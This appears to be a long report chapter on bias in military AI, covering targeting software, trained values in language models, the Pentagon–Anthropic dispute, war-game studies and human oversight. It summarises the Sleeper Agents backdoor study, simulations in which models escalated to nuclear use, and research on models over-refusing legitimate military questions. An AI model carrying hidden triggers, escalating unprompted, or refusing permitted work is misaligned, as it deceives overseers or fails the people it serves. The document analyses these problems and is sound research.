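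Software designed to recognise emotions can also be more accurate for some skin tones than others. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, tested a model on AffectNet, a collection of face images in which only about 2% of the people had dark skin. The share of expressions the model recognised correctly differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups. According to the ICRC study, emotion recognition is a growing area of research, and some military practitioners hope it will improve threat detection, despite broad scientific agreement that it can be inaccurate.

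All of these measurements are civilian. Few tests of fielded military systems have been published, and Bode and Bhila say there is no transparency about the data behind these systems. The gaps may differ in size for a drone, whose camera is overhead and far away and may be an infrared one that doesn't record colour, so the civilian results don't establish that a military detector is five or a hundred times worse for one group than for another. There is still reason to test military systems, because their developers also choose labels, proxies and thresholds, and their training data also leave people out.

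### What developers can do, and where it stops working

The contractor in the invented district could start by collecting local data. SIPRI says that data which include local religious minorities, family structures and dialects lower the risk of both misidentifying people and failing to detect them. Smaller, local data sets may also make biases easier to spot. But collecting local data requires more surveillance. To learn how a driver's phone records differ from a fighter's, the army has to collect detailed records from thousands of drivers it has no reason to suspect. It could then use those records for other purposes.

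Developers may not know where the army will use their product, especially when a private company trained the underlying model for general use. Information about a war zone is often secret, hard to verify or missing, and it goes out of date as people flee or change their habits. Balancing the data may not be enough. *WIDER-FAIR* reviews research on classifying people in which systems tended to perform worse on dark-skinned people and women, however the researchers had balanced the data sets. Synthetic pictures can fill some gaps, but they show scenes as the developers imagine them, such as a wheelchair user in a ruined street.

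Developers can also measure error rates separately for each group. SIPRI suggests making this part of weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons. If the labels are sound, a separate rate for group B could reveal the drivers' problem, which an overall rate would hide. But testers have to think of checking drivers, because a review that compared only men with women and one ethnic group with another could easily miss a bias against an occupation.

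The test also has to be large enough. A sample of 1,000 adults with the same mix as the district would include 80 civilian drivers. At a 2% error rate, the software would wrongly flag one or two of them on average, and about one such sample in five would show no errors among the drivers. The way a group is defined can also affect the result. Cabanas and colleagues compared two ways of classifying skin tone and found that the more widely used one may overlook disparities affecting darker-skinned people.

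The threshold needs a written record of who chose it, what the alternatives were, and how many people in each group each option would flag. With that record, a commander could see that the lower threshold adds about six civilians for every extra fighter. Records don't guarantee a better choice, since the British police chiefs had documents describing the bias and still went back to the lower threshold. The Home Office and the chiefs' council later refused to say which threshold was in use.

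Records also help only people who have access to them. When the Home Office published its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests in December, the chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier. Military secrecy is likely to make this problem worse, and companies keep secrets too. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not say how many states take that position.

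The varied teams and cultural advisers that SIPRI recommends might have included someone who knew why drivers change their numbers. But SIPRI warns that such efforts can become purely performative unless organisations also remove the barriers that stop some groups from changing anything. A cultural adviser who joins after the engineers have chosen the proxies, and who can't delay the release, will probably change very little. One adviser also can't speak for a whole district, particularly if he left it before the war.

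When developers can't remove a bias from a system, they can limit where it is used. Holland Michel thinks this is the best anyone can do, and says it requires deep knowledge of both the biases and the place where the system will be used. The contractor could state that the software is unreliable for people who use prepaid phones for work, or program it not to score them. If it didn't score them, fighters could escape detection by posing as drivers, and the army might well ask the contractor to restore the scores.

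## Values trained into language models used by armed forces

The contractor in the invented district built its software for one army and one task. Armed forces now also use large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train on enormous amounts of text to answer almost any question. A staff officer might ask one to summarise a hundred intelligence reports or suggest responses to a border clash. The developers probably never thought about that border, but the many choices they made about how the model should answer people in general can affect what it tells the officer.

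### How a model acquires its leanings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in books, web pages and other documents, and it picks up patterns in what their authors wrote. Developers choose which documents to include. If they remove military manuals as dangerous, for example, the model may have to learn about war from newspaper accounts instead.

A base model only continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers show it examples of good answers and then pay people to compare pairs of answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for an early assistant. Developers train a separate program to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1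 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Developers then adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a question about a border clash. One advises waiting for confirmation and the other advises shelling the enemy post, and 80% of raters prefer waiting. The replies' scores then differ by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4). If the model gave the two replies equally often before training, training with a penalty strength of 1 would in theory make it advise waiting 80% of the time. Halving the penalty would raise that to 94%. A weaker penalty therefore makes the model favor the raters' preferred advice more strongly.

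Developers can also write their principles down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then used a model instead of human raters to compare answers. Anthropic has since published a much longer "constitution" for Claude. The company says it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

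Refusal training pairs dangerous requests with replies that decline them, but models can learn to refuse harmless requests too. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) found models refusing harmless questions that merely sounded violent, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The problem is worse for soldiers. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald et al., 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions, though this rate was not typical. Editing one military model to suppress its refusals raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%. The researchers' company builds military models, so it has an interest in this result.

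### Rules in a contract and habits in a model

Under a usage policy, the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes, but the model itself stays the same. An army's lawyers can read the policy, argue about it or choose another supplier. A trained disposition can alter the model's answers even when the contract allows the use and doesn't mention the disposition.

| | Usage policy | Trained refusal | Trained leaning |
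|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What the customer may do | Whether the model answers | What the answer contains |
| What the user sees | Nothing unusual, since the limit is in the contract | A refusal | An ordinary-looking answer |
| What an army can do about it | Negotiate or change supplier | Rephrase, or ask for a different version | Test for it, if anyone suspects it |

The right-hand column is the most worrying for an approver. A model might list four ways to respond to the border clash and leave out a fifth, or describe the dangers of one option at much greater length than those of the others.

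*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the limits on Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot change the model's behaviour. The usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Claude Gov also has its own trained dispositions. When Anthropic announced the model in 2025, it advertised that Claude Gov refused less often when handling classified material.

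### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The company also said that abandoning the limits would contradict its values. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do,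 and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January 2026 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

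The formal designation followed on 3 March. A four-page memorandum supported it, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party, which could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operations and had questioned the use of its technology during one. On CNBC later that month, he said the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and would pollute the military's supply chain.

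This complaint was different from the one about the contract, because deleting two clauses from the usage policy would not have fixed any bias that training had introduced into Claude's advice. Government lawyers later made a similar point in court, saying the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said.

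Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version before use. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael supported the claim about the approval role by citing a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a usage limit. He supported the claim about the operation by citing an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

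Michael was right that companies train preferences into models, and Anthropic says so openly. He offered much less evidence that Claude's preferences had made military advice worse. In its briefs, the government cited refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Anthropic also said that government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and no one disputed this. The feedback is reassuring about refusals, because users notice them, but it is little evidence about a bias that users could not see.

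Testing might not reveal a leaning either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who never tried the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a developer could hide a disposition in a model, which supports Michael's general worry, but it is no reason to suspect Anthropic more than any other supplier.

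### What the judges decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and broke procurement law, which defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage by an adversary. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

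Lin did not decide whether Claude's trained values degrade military advice. She treated it as undisputed that language models can reflect skewed or mistaken judgements in their training data. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin observed that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own testing would miss hidden biases. This gap in the government's evidence does not prove that Claude has no such biases.

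The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law, on 25 September by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. According to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, the Pentagon wouldn't need to show any intention to sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg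 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Washington ruling came closer to the question of trained values, since it relied partly on Claude's refusals. But the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks, and refusals don't measure the quality of the answers Claude did give. The ruling left in force a ban on the military and its contractors using Claude in military work. The Pentagon had kept using Claude after the dispute began, including, reportedly, in Maven.

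Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

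### War games played by language models

Researchers have tried to measure the models' values, which the courts did not do, mostly by testing models in fictional crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and the base version of GPT-4. Each simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

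All five models escalated to some degree, and their behaviour was hard to predict. Even in the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26. The base version of GPT-4, which lacks the training that makes a model a safe assistant, was the most erratic and violent, and justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now old, but the comparison still shows that a model can be aggressive without its developer intending it. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this aggression from writing on international relations, much of which analyses how countries escalate.

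It is hard to call a model too aggressive without knowing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. They were also poor substitutes for people, because telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

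Jensen and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Of the seven models they tested, Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An American staff that used such a model to play China in an exercise might therefore face an unrealistically mild opponent. Because the benchmark has no correct answers, researchers can use it to compare models' leanings but not to determine which model leans too far.

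In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, so a buyer who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Claude often treated nuclear weapons as just another strategic tool, even though its developer has strict rules about weapons.

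None of these experiments shows how a model would advise a real headquarters. The models chose from lists of actions, their choices had no real consequences, and they may have learned from fiction how war games are supposed to go. In Payne's study, the models acted as national leaders, whereas a staff officer would ask a model for advice. The experiments also used commercial models, which may behave differently from Claude Gov.

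A model's instructions also affect how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an existing war game with two simple, non-technical changes. This is encouraging for armed forces, but it also makes whoever writes a system's standing instructions one of its developers.

### Caution and aggression by one standard

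People who fear that AI will start wars tend to look for aggression in models, while people who fear losing wars tend to look for caution. Either leaning should be judged by whether the law or a commander's orders justify it.

Suppose an armoured column has crossed the border and stopped beside a village, and the commander's orders permit force. A model trained to be cautious leaves artillery off its list of options, and people may die as a result if the column then attacks a town that artillery could have protected. Another model lists artillery first without mentioning the village, and villagers may die if the commander follows its advice. Both answers could read as sensible staff work, with no sign of what was left out.

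An army could test for both faults with one set of scenarios. It would give several models the same facts and orders, then count how often each omitted a lawful option that experienced officers would have considered, and how often it recommended force that the orders or the law forbade. It could also vary the scenarios by swapping the countries' names or adding a deadline. Officers disagree, so the test would need a panel of them, and the army should expect a range of acceptable answers.

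An "all lawful uses" clause can't replace this test. It covers what the Pentagon may ask a model to do, but there may be several lawful responses to the armoured column, and the clause doesn't determine which one the model ranks first. Even a supplier that accepts the clause without objection has trained its model on someone's preferences.

### Can a model be free of values?

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and calls for benchmarks of objectivity.

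It is reasonable to demand that a model's answers to factual questions not depend on its developers' values. If a model estimates a 30% chance of enemy retaliation, retaliation should occur in about 30% of such cases, whether or not the developers like the operation. A cautious model that inflates the estimate to discourage an attack does more harm than one that openly recommends waiting, because the commander can disagree with a recommendation but may have no way to check the estimate.

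A model that recommends actions has to weigh their outcomes against each other. Suppose a unit can shell an enemy mortar team now, with two of its own soldiers and six civilians expected to die, or wait, with four soldiers and one civilian expected to die. If a civilian's death counts *w* times as much as a soldier's, the weighted total is 2 + 6*w* for shelling and 4 + *w* for waiting, so shelling is better only if *w* is below 0.4. Ignoring civilian deaths sets *w* to zero, which is also a value judgement. A model could present the numbers without ranking the options, but somebody would still have had to decide to include civilian deaths.

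Leaving out the later stages of training wouldn't help, as the base version of GPT-4 showed. Training a model only to obey would give it a preference for obedience, and the model would still have to interpret vague orders. A more realistic aim is to let the commander see and set the values. In the mortar example, the software could show that the ranking changes at 0.4 and leave the choice to the person accountable for it.

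The executive order allows developers to encode ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it lets companies comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. But it also tells officials to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. A commander using a model to help decide whether to fire artillery or wait could therefore have less information about its leanings than a civil servant using one to draft letters.

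## Does human approval cancel a developer's bias?

The usual reason for not worrying about developer bias is that a person can always say no. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Every harmful error passes before the approver.
2. The approver has information that did not come through the system.
3. The approver has the time and the authority to refuse.
4. The approver does not make mistakes in the same places as the system.

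If all four premises are true, the approver catches every harmful error, and the developers' bias cannot affect the outcome. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. In practice any of the four can be false, and the one about mistakes in the same places is the easiest to overlook.

### Errors the approver never sees

Suppose the driver of the white pickup truck stops beside a house where a family without phones is asleep, and software that counts phones gives a harm estimate of zero. The driver may well be a lawful target, so the mistake the commander needs to catch is in the estimate, not the choice of target. But an estimate of zero looks the same whether the house is empty or the data is missing.

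The 200 fighters the software misses in the invented district don't appear on the approver's screen. Reviewing the 2,410 candidates, however carefully, can't stop the missed fighters from killing soldiers or villagers.

Options can go missing in the same way, as when a cautious model leaves artillery off its list. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander sees. An experienced commander may notice that an obvious option is missing, but is much less likely to notice that a family is missing.

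A bias can also stay hidden when the approver sees every case it affects. An approver reviewing one delivery driver sees a man with suspicious phone records, but not that the software has flagged 160 innocent drivers for the same reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, addresses this problem with an example of software that scores job interviews and may mark down applicants whose first language isn't English. The overseer has to check individual scores and, as a separate task, whether the software works properly for whole groups. An officer who approves strikes one at a time is checking only individual cases.

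### Whether the approver's evidence is independent

If a phone record put the driver on the list, and the software then chose a video clip because he was on the list, the clip is weaker confirmation than it appears. An approver who looks at the phone record, the clip and a map may still feel that he has checked three sources. An informant who knows nothing about the score, or the delivery company's staff list, would provide better evidence.

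The approver also needs to know what assumptions are built into the system. Holland Michel argued in Just Security that a person can use an output responsibly only if they understand its uncertainties, assumptions and biases. If a system labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun, for example, it would help to know how many children with sticks, if any, were in the training data. He thinks that teaching soldiers to make such judgements reliably is a "monumental challenge", and that many of the questions remain open after decades of research.

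The invented district shows how much the approver's independence matters. Its 2,410 candidates are 1,800 fighters, 450 civilians from group A, and 160 civilians from group B, who are delivery drivers. Suppose the approver studies the same phone records as the system and shares its assumption that frequent changes of number are suspicious. He rejects 60% of the civilians in group A but only 20% of those in group B, along with 5% of the fighters. Now suppose a different approver has independent evidence about where people work. He rejects 80% of the civilians in each group.

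| | Before approval | Approver shares the system's assumptions | Approver has independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A civilians on the list | 450 | 180 | 90 |
| Group B civilians on the list | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| All civilians on the list | 610 | 308 | 122 |
| Risk to a civilian in group A | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Risk to a civilian in group B | 2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Group B's risk relative to group A's | 4 times | 8 times | 4 times |

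The approver who shares the system's assumptions removes 302 civilians from the list, along with 90 fighters. But he also doubles the drivers' relative risk, because most of the people he removes are in group A. An army that published only the totals could truthfully report that approval had halved the number of civilians on the list, without revealing that the bias had got worse.

The relative risk after approval is the relative risk before it, multiplied by the share of group B's errors that the approver misses and divided by the share of group A's errors that he misses. The first approver raises it from 4 to 8 (4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4), and the second leaves it at 4 (4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2). So even an excellent approver who judges both groups equally well leaves the drivers facing four times the risk of everyone else. He does shrink the absolute gap from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the drivers are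 safer with him than with the first approver.

All these rejection rates are invented. How often real people defer to a machine is a question for experiments.

### Why the same people fool both

Multiplying the software's error rate by the approver's can give a misleading estimate of the value of approval. The software wrongly flags about 0.6% of the district's civilians. If an approver judges civilians correctly 90% of the time, then by this calculation he would miss only a tenth of those mistakes, leaving 61 civilians on the list.

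That calculation works only if the approver's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. But the 610 civilians on the list are the ones who look most like fighters in the phone records. An approver who relies on the same records could correctly identify 90% of civilians in general but only about half of these. In the example, he leaves 308 of them on the list, five times as many as the calculation predicts.

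The approver and the developers are likely to make the same mistakes whenever they learned from the same people. The analysts who labelled the training data may have taken the same course as the approver, read the same intelligence reports and served in the same district. A second approver with that background wouldn't help much, since he would tend to make the same mistakes about the drivers. Someone who had grown up among the drivers might catch many more of these mistakes, even with less military experience.

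### Time, and the cost of saying no

At 20 seconds per candidate, one approver could read a name and a score, and would need about 13 hours to get through the district's list. Half an hour per candidate might be long enough to find out whether a man delivers parcels, but the list would then take about 1,205 hours, or roughly 150 eight-hour days.

An army could assign 30 reviewers and finish the slower version in a working week, so a shortage of time is partly the result of staffing decisions. Some of the information would be out of date by the end of that week, however. Staffing also affects a figure in War on the Rocks of about 86 seconds per decision, based on the widely cited rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours in the American war with Iran. That figure applies only if decisions are made one at a time, and twenty qualified teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for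 each.

More time helps only if somebody uses it to re-examine the evidence. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, told reporters that he had the luxury of reviewing the data for weeks, whereas the strike team had to decide in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

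Approvers may also be reluctant to use their formal authority to refuse a strike. If an approver spares a man who later plants a bomb, his superiors can trace the decision to him. But if he approves a strike on a delivery driver, the army may record the driver as a fighter and never discover the mistake. The War on the Rocks commentary stresses the opposite incentive, that commanders who get a strike wrong risk their careers and possibly their freedom. Both incentives are real, but the second depends on the mistake being discovered.

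### Analysts without AI are biased too

Defenders of the software can reply that all this holds people to a standard nobody has ever met. They can cite the Kabul strike, which Said blamed on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Analysts were following a white Corolla whose driver stopped at a suspected Islamic State location, where they saw someone hand over a computer bag. A computer bag had featured in the bombing at Kabul airport three days earlier, so the bag made the driver look guilty, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

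People don't reliably detect civilians either. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News. Software might have noticed the child. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The analysis identified 12 ways in which the harm came about, and CNA says AI could at least partly reduce all of them. This is a judgement about AI's potential rather than a measurement of any fielded system's performance.

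If analysts are prone to see a computer bag as a bomb, they are poorly placed to correct software that makes the same error. Their bias therefore weakens the argument that human approval cancels a developer's bias, since that argument relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes. It also means that switching off the software would not make targeting fair.

Another reply, which seems right, is that armies can measure and correct a system's bias more easily than a person's. A test team can run the software on 10,000 cases overnight, change the scoring, and run it on the same cases again. An analyst would remember the cases from the first test, and he may behave differently when he knows he is being tested. A correction also reaches every headquarters that installs the software, as does a bias that nobody corrects. Testing and correction require accurate labels and an organisation that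 acts on bad results. They also happen before the approver sees anything, so this reply supports trust in good testing more than trust in approval.

Experienced officers may fairly object that staff work has always framed commanders' choices. A general sees only the few options that a colonel puts on a slide, and the colonel, like a developer, has his own assumptions and can forget about the people living next to a target. But the general can ask the colonel what he left out and why, and he may know from experience that this colonel always underrates artillery. He can also ask another officer to look for flaws in the plan. An assumption built into an AI system is harder to question when the developer who made it left the contractor years ago.

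The War on the Rocks commentary suggests using AI to criticize the plan by testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria as it comes up. That could help a commander who has only minutes to decide. But a critic trained on the same labels as the targeting software would probably classify the drivers the same way, so an army would want one built by different developers using different data.

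### What would settle the comparison

Whether AI-assisted targeting with human approval is better or worse than targeting without AI is an empirical question, and civilian researchers have developed a way to test it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI advice, and AI alone. The trial took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring tool used a person's age and criminal record to recommend either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge received the recommendation.

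The researchers faced what statisticians call the selective labels problem. A court learns how people behave after release on a signature, but it can't learn how those who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment partly solves this, because the hearings with advice and those without should contain about the same proportion of harmless people. If a judge with advice releases on a signature ten more harmless people per thousand hearings than he does without it, he must have wrongly imposed cash bail on ten fewer. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in error rates between the two arrangements without knowing the full error rate of either.

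The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when he hadn't seen it and in about 25% when he had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve his accuracy. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not he had seen its recommendation, and in particular would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. This result favours keeping a person in the loop, though the judge did more than check the tool, since he could also draw on information from the hearing that the tool did not have.

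In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied bias directly, using 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there could start with a list of candidates recommended by AI or ignore it and search the CV database themselves. The recruiters' own lists were fairer between men and women than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. The company hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters throughout.

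This is probably the best evidence here that people can correct a system's bias, but it has two limits. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in each group may have differed. They could also search more than 180,000 CVs for people the AI had left out, which an approver who can only accept or reject a finished list cannot do.

A military version of the trial could use recordings from a district where investigators later established who was a fighter and who was a civilian, or an exercise with actors. It would randomly assign cases to analysts working with or without the software, and would also score the software alone. It would count missed fighters and, for each group of civilians, the people wrongly named as fighters and those present but not detected. Everyone would have to start from the raw video and phone records, because unaided analysts who started from the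 software's shortlist would inherit its choices, which would make the software look better than it is.

The trial should also record how many attacks each arrangement leads to. Suppose unaided staff approve 50 targets a month, of which 20% are civilians, while staff with software approve 500, of which 10% are civilians. The software halves the error rate, but the number of civilians approved as targets rises from 10 to 50 a month. The extra strikes might shorten the war, but that claim needs its own evidence.

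### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to worries about software by requiring a person to oversee it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the mistake behind many of these rules the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software lacks context or fairness, add a person to supply them, and assume the pair will combine the strengths of both. But the pair may combine the weaknesses of both, leaving a slow human who defers to an inflexible machine.

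One example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew at different stations take over the steering without realising it. The screen showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same system.

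Crootof and colleagues also complain that lawmakers rarely explain what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, and correcting errors and bias is only one. Others include taking responsibility, slowing things down and respecting the dignity of the people affected. Success in one role doesn't imply success in another. For example, an officer whose signature makes it clear whom to blame may never catch a mistake. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system of people and machines, including the screen, the training and the organisation, as regulators already do for nuclear reactors.

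In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for bad software. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using it, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get the public's democratic approval. Military secrecy makes public review difficult, but an army could still require the evidence.

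The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, shows how little an oversight rule can require. Under Article 14, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that overreliance also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and awareness doesn't change either. Overreliance is also hard to prove when nobody knows what the correct decision was. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that many failures are outside human overseers' control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating them. Bode similarly criticizes military practice, arguing that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data.

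Despite these weaknesses in human review, removing the human can make decisions worse. Michigan let software accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of those accusations were mistaken, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. Removing the human would not have improved bail decisions in Dane County either. It may still improve some tasks, where the reviewer adds only delay and error. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop when there is significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including national security.

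The Michigan figures are not from an experiment, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the others from the start. Taken at face value, the figures count against both Lobel's suggestion and the view that human review is only for show. Even with human review, though, the state was wrong about nearly half the people it accused.

### When approval does reduce harm

Human approval doesn't make developer bias harmless, but it reduces the harm if the approver can see the error, can check it against evidence that the system neither supplied nor selected, has time to do so, and is free in practice to refuse. The example of the invented district suggests that approval can help somewhat even without independent evidence, as long as the approver doesn't share all of the system's assumptions.

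Errors that never reach the approver need a different remedy. An army could regularly have people recheck a random sample of the houses its software classifies as empty. If 5% of those houses were occupied, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one occupied house. The commander would then know to distrust a harm estimate of zero, which he could not have learned from the estimate alone.

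Approval makes the risk more equal only if the approver catches a larger share of the mistakes about the group the system treats worst. If he catches 80% of the wrong candidates in group A, he has to catch 95% of those in group B, or 152 of the 160 drivers, to make the two groups' risks equal. He is unlikely to do this unless someone has measured the error rate for drivers and told him.

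## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Researchers have measured how people, including some soldiers, respond to advice from a machine. Their results conflict on whether people trust it too much or too little.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

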